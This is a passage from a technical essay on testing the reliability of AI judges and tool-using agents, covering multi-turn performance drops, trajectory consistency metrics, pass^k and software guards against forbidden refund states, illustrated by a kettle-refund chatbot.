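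Dividing a rule into steps does not by itself make judgments consistent. In half of Zhang's instructions, the judge had to assess each claim in a reply separately, but the results from these instructions still varied widely with the wording. In the study by Maple and colleagues, people agreed less on the parts of the verdict than on the verdict itself.

The tester can report the judge's remaining errors and allow for them in the result. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, along with any difference between conditions. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a significance test that accounts for these error rates. In simulations, the test kept the chance of wrongly certifying an unsafe model below 5% even when the judge had a false positive rate of 70%. But with a judge that poor, it often failed to certify safe models, and collecting more verdicts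 did not make up for the judge's errors.

The same approach can give a range for the kettle chatbot. Suppose human labels put the judge's sensitivity at 0.80 and its specificity on the paraphrase between 0.90 and 0.95. If the judge flags violations in 14.2% of replies, the true rate is between 6.0% and 12.3%, before allowing for sampling error. The paraphrase then fails a limit of 5% and passes a limit of 15%. For a limit of 10%, the result is undecided until people label more replies.

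## Whether to assess single answers, dialogues or whole agent runs

A customer who wants to return a kettle may need to exchange several messages with a shop's chatbot. The chatbot asks for the receipt, the customer finds it, and the chatbot gives its answer. If the shop turns the chatbot into an agent, a system that can use tools such as an order database and a payment service, it may then issue the refund itself. A trajectory is the sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one agent run.

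All five definitions compare replies to two versions of an input, but over several turns the tester controls only the first input. Let $x$ be the customer's first message, $a_t$ the system's output at step $t$, $o_t$ whatever comes back from the customer or a tool, and $h_t$ everything before step $t$, so that $h_1 = x$. A trajectory τ of $n$ steps then has probability

$$P(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid h_t)\, Q(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

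where $Q$ describes how the customer and the tools respond. A perturbation of $x$ can change the first output, and through it every later $h_t$. Paraphrase B, for example, makes the chatbot ask for the receipt more often. A customer who gets that question will answer it, while one who gets the rule may just say thank you. The chatbot's second replies then respond to different histories, so a difference between them isn't evidence of a fault, and both conversations may end with the right result.

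### How deviations add up

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of a deviation that matters, such as opening the wrong order. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one deviation in 50 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

With a 1% chance of deviation at each of 50 steps, an additive error budget, which assumes the worst case, would put the risk for the whole run at 50%. If the agent notices and repairs three quarters of its deviations before they do harm, the rate of lasting deviations falls to 0.25% per step, and the chance of at least one over 50 steps is about 12%.

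Steps in real agent runs are not independent. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed about 7,000 runs in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks with tools, three times each. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. When an agent called a tool outside the list, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside the list too. If deviations clustered this strongly but still averaged 1% per step, the chance of at least one in 50 steps would be about 32%, because the same number of deviations would fall in fewer runs. But a run with one deviation would tend to have more, which would make recovery harder.

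### The same task over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured how language models perform when a user reveals a task gradually. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces. The tasks covered programming, database queries, tool use, mathematics, captions and summaries. Each model received the whole instruction in one message, a list of the pieces in one message, or the pieces over several turns from a language model that played the user. The study included 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

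When models received the pieces of an instruction together in a list, they kept 95% of their score on the complete instruction, which shows that splitting it had lost little information. When the same pieces were spread over several turns, scores fell by an average of 39%. The simulation stopped as soon as a model gave a correct answer, so models often had several attempts in the multi-turn condition and still did worse.

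Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times to separate ability from reliability. They measured a model's best performance by the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Over several turns, best performance fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to a gap of about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but they didn't do it in every run.

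Setting the temperature to zero helped much less in multi-turn conversations than with single messages. It cut GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 on complete instructions, but a gap of about 30 points remained over several turns, even when the simulated user was also at temperature zero. A difference of a few words in an early reply can change everything that follows. The models also tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too soon and then rely on it. Restating all the pieces of the instructions at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below its 93.0 on complete instructions.

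Those models are now old, but newer ones show the problem too. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations that end with a known problem, so the original answer key still applies. In them, the user reveals details late, revises them or switches from a related task. The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy in percent.

| What happens in the conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
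|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two late details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two task switches | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Details that arrived late reduced performance only slightly except in web research, and task switches reduced it most in mathematics and database queries. The smaller differences may be noise, since the software test had only 50 problems and the research test 100. On database queries with task switches, restating at every turn what the user currently wanted raised accuracy from 65% to 75%.

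*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop. Across eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, average accuracy fell from 91.7% when the task came in one message to 55.4% when it came in pieces. Accuracy fell least on code, where GPT-5.6 Luna went from 96% to 93%. The overall drop may be larger partly because Chen and colleagues split up the whole task, while Tack and colleagues held back only two details in their simplest test.

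The test itself may also account for some of the drop. When database query tasks were given in pieces, five of the eight models, ranging from the mid-sized Gemma 4 26B to Claude Sonnet 5, scored 42% or 43%. Models of such different ability would not normally score so similarly. The cause may be the dialogue format or the scoring, because Chen and colleagues took their tasks from Laban's collection, where the list condition had shown that the pieces contained enough information.

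Results from other settings are similar. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports losses on questions that require several facts, with or without a search tool, and finds that splitting a question also changes which documents the search returns. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real exchanges with patients, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. But follow-up questions may be harder, so this drop is weaker evidence than a comparison on identical tasks.

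### Which changes to a conversation should not matter

A tester who reorders a conversation needs to know whether the result should change. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecPath*, give a usable rule for coding agents. Let $M_t$ be the set of requirements in force after message $t$. Each message adds some requirements, $A_t$, and cancels others, $D_t$:

$$M_t = (M_{t-1} \setminus D_t) \cup A_t$$

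Two histories are equivalent if they end with the same set. The agent may write different programs for them, but both programs should pass the same tests.

For the kettle, the customer can mention the purchase date, the unopened box and the receipt in any order, because each message only adds a fact. Corrections depend on order. If the customer says "It's unopened" and then "sorry, I've opened it", swapping the two messages changes the final claim from opened to unopened. Consent does too, so if a tester moves "yes, go ahead" to before the agent has named the amount, that changes what the customer has agreed to.

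A side discussion that doesn't change what the user wants shouldn't change the result either. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two messages to the middle of a conversation. In the control edits, the user either just clarified a requirement or proposed a change and then rejected it, as when a shopper buying four bags considers buying two instead but decides against it. In the target edit, the user accepted the change.

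Average accuracy was 55.4% with no addition, 51.0% after a clarification, 49.9% after an accepted change and 47.4% after a rejected one. Rejected content appeared in about 60% of the new errors that followed a rejection. In a test of four models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, while four clarifications lowered it by 8.1 points.

Wu and colleagues found no such fall in average accuracy. They gave 14 combinations of model and agent software five tasks from real code changes. The agents met the final requirements 78.8% of the time when one message stated them directly, and 78.7% on average across four equivalent histories that repeated, split, replaced or cancelled requirements. But in 35 of 100 cases where the agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of the other four.

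Chance alone could produce a figure like this. An agent that passed 90% of the time under every history would fail at least one of four further runs in 34% of cases ($1 - 0.9^4$). The most failures occurred when the requirements were merely repeated, which also suggests that chance played a large part. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs vary. Running the direct version four more times would show how many of the 35 failures the histories caused.

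The evidence on the effect of reordering alone is mixed. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), changing the order of items without changing the meaning had no measurable effect on any model. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) reordered the turns of artificial dialogues, and 8.5% to 18.5% of answers changed under exact matching. On other dialogues, a language model judge found changed content in 50% to 85% of cases. The study left these results out of its main claims because the scoring methods differed too much.

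### What an agent could keep stable

Suppose the shop's agent has tools to look up an order, check the returns policy, pay a refund and cancel a payment. Each of four runs ends with one £30 refund for the unopened kettle.

| Run | Tool calls in order | Similarity to run 1 | Rules kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up, check, pay | 1.00 | Yes |
| 2 | Check, look up, pay | 0.33 | Yes |
| 3 | Pay, look up, check | 0.33 | No, it paid before checking |
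| 4 | Look up, check, pay, pay, cancel | 0.60 | No, it paid twice |

A tester could require a stable final state, a stable sequence of actions, compliance with the rules at every step, or a stable cost. All four runs pass on final state. This requirement is the easiest to check, because a program can compare two database records exactly, whatever the agent wrote to the customer. But checking only the final state misses that the agent in run 3 paid before checking, and that the customer in run 4 temporarily had £60.

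The similarity column compares sequences of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. The harmless reordering in run 2 and the dangerous one in run 3 get the same score, and the double payment scores as most similar to run 1. Only the compliance test separates the good runs from the bad ones. Counting calls would flag run 4, which used five instead of three, but it would also flag a careful run that checked the policy twice.

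### A set of reliability measures

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure all four properties. Their twelve metrics fall under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For outcome consistency, they run each of $T$ tasks $K$ times and record the share of successes, $\hat p_t$:

$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t\,(1 - \hat p_t)$$

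With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0.36 if the runs split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score, because the metric is designed to exclude ability. The score is also biased upwards when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0.

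Trajectory consistency has two versions, each an average over tasks and over all pairs of runs $i$ and $j$ of the same task:

$$C^{d}_{\text{traj}} = 1 - \operatorname{avg}\, JS(p_i, p_j), \qquad C^{s}_{\text{traj}} = 1 - \operatorname{avg}\, \frac{\text{edits}(a_i, a_j)}{\max(|a_i|, |a_j|)}$$

The first measure compares how often each kind of action occurs, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, and ignores order. The second compares the sequences $a_i$ and $a_j$ by edit distance, as in the kettle table. Runs 1 and 2 score 1 on the first measure and 0.33 on the second. Resource consistency is $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the amount used divided by its mean, averaged over resources such as time and money.

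Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as the ratio of accuracy under perturbation to original accuracy, capped at 1 so that gains don't count. Some tests of whether a score is maintained use the same ratio without the cap. They calculate the ratio for three kinds of perturbation. Faults make tools time out or return errors. Environment changes rename or reorder the data that tools return, or alter formats such as dates. Prompt changes paraphrase the instruction. Faults and environment changes have no counterpart in a test of single answers, because they affect the agent partway through a run.

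The predictability metrics measure how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and distinguishes its successes from its failures. The safety metrics measure how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that broke a rule in 1% of tasks, always with the worst consequences, would still score 0.99 for safety.

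They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, including refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They then tested the agents with five paraphrases of each task, tool faults with a probability of 0.2, and changed data formats.

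Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the 24 months of model releases. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The separate measures moved differently:

- **Consistency.** Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
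- **Robustness.** Most models coped well with faults and changed formats, but paraphrases still hurt many of them, and the size of the effect differed greatly between models.
- **Predictability.** Stated confidence came closer to actual success rates in recent models. Its ability to separate successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.
- **Safety.** Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models.

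The paraphrase result is the most relevant to robustness standards because the agents handled a broken tool better than a reworded request. This may be because the faults were mild; Rabanser and colleagues say their perturbations cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice. They also used one agent program per benchmark and a language model to judge safety. Because the overall score includes trajectory consistency, an agent can lose points for reaching the right result by a different route.

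### Succeeding every time

A shop may care less about the average run than about whether the agent gets every customer's refund right. τ-bench introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that all $k$ independent runs of a task succeed. If one run succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass^k is the chance that all $k$ runs succeed, while pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.9$, then for $k = 8$ pass^k is about 0.43 and pass@k is almost 1. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try eight solutions and keep the one that works, but pass^k is better for a refund agent because the shop can't pick the best of eight payments.

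Small differences in success rate between wordings grow when every run has to succeed. The kettle chatbot gives an acceptable reply 94% of the time to the original question and 85% of the time to paraphrase A. The chance of eight acceptable replies in a row is 61% for the original and 27% for the paraphrase, so the gap grows from 9 percentage points to 34.

The tester has to calculate $p^k$ for each task before averaging. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.43. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average accuracy but a pass^8 of 0.90. The second agent is easier to deploy safely if the shop can identify the tasks it fails and send them to a person.

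### Whether agents should take the same path

Stable paths make auditing easier. If refunds nearly always follow the same steps, a reviewer can quickly spot an unusual one, and the shop knows which records to check when something goes wrong.

There is also some evidence that successful runs resemble each other. Lee compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, and scored from 0 to 1 how much each run's tools overlapped with the usual ones. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average. The gap was close to zero for the first half of the run and became clear only after three quarters of it.

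Lee concludes that leaving the usual path causes failure. The comparison rules out differences in ability or difficulty, but an earlier mistake may lead an agent to use unusual tools. The gap's late appearance fits both explanations. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the least overlap, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate by 8.8 points. A refund agent could be restarted only before it pays, because it might pay again if restarted afterwards.

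*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar link in 1,140 runs by six models. Agents that called the same tools in the same order succeeded more often, while differences in the details they passed to the tools had no significant effect. The second finding would be a poor guide for the shop, because the refund amount is one of those details.

The timing of a difference between runs matters less than it might seem. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agreement between runs at the second step predicted wrong final answers barely better than chance. Agreement on the final answers was a stronger signal.

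An agent can vary its path without succeeding less often. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) compares two training methods on simulated household tasks. When told to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, an agent trained with one method took almost the same route in all eight runs, while an agent trained with the other used three strategies. Both agents succeeded every time. Knowing several routes could help when one is blocked, though these runs did not test that.

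An agent that follows a rigid path may also be ignoring its surroundings. In *Align While Search* (2025), an agent built on GPT-4o-mini searched for objects in homes whose layout changed every time. Of its action sequences, 21% were distinct, compared with 50% for the study's own method. A new layout is a target edit for the search path, so repeating the old path was a fault.

Rabanser and colleagues let users drop trajectory consistency when they value flexibility. For the refund agent, it makes more sense to constrain only the parts of the path that a rule requires. The agent must look up the order and check the policy before it pays, but it can do those two steps in either order. Under this test, run 2 passes and run 3 fails. The shop can still log the full path for its auditors without treating every difference as an error.

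### States the agent must never reach

Such rules make the question one of reachability, which part 2 of the ISO/IEC series defines for agents. The draft of part 3 describes reachability as a variation of stability or sensitivity in which the agent uses the network "in a loop". The inputs form a coherent sequence of actions over time, so the tester no longer treats them as independent.

ISO/IEC warns that statistical tests can miss sequences that lead to a forbidden state, and that the probability of those missed sequences is hard to assess. The draft therefore limits these tests to systems with a small enough output space, and calls for enough sequences to cover it. An agent that chooses among ten tool calls at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ possible sequences, not counting the different messages it could write.

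Grouping the states makes the problem smaller. For the kettle, the tester could record whether the agent has looked up the order, whether it has checked the policy, and whether it has refunded nothing, the right amount or too much. This gives 12 states, of which seven are forbidden. Four have too large a refund, and three have the right refund but lack the order lookup, the policy check or both. Run 3 enters a forbidden state with its first action, and run 4 with its second payment.

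The grouping makes violations easy to count, but a rare sequence of messages could still cause a violation. If none of 3,000 test runs enters a forbidden state, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1% for conversations like those in the test. A shop with 10,000 returns a year could still have up to ten violations, and more if customers word their requests differently from those in the test.

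The shop can do better by changing the payment service instead of the model. The service could refuse to pay unless its log shows both checks, the amount is no more than the price, and no earlier refund exists for the order. The forbidden states then become unreachable, whatever the model writes. The rule against a second refund also prevents a double payment when the service times out after paying and the agent sensibly retries. The engineer has to verify only a short ordinary program, which formal methods can handle.

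*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes something similar for banks. A profile states how much an agent does on its own, where it operates, which classes of action it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. At the highest level of autonomy, software must block any action outside those limits. An agent that fails a minimum safety requirement gets no profile, however good its average performance. A new model or tool can void an existing profile.

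Software can block only the states it can recognise. The payment service can check that an order exists and that nobody has refunded it, but not whether the customer has opened the kettle. If the customer falsely says the kettle is unopened, or the agent misreads a truthful statement that it has been opened, the agent can still pay a refund the policy forbids. For that rule, the shop has to either estimate the violation rate from test runs or hold the payment until someone has inspected the kettle.
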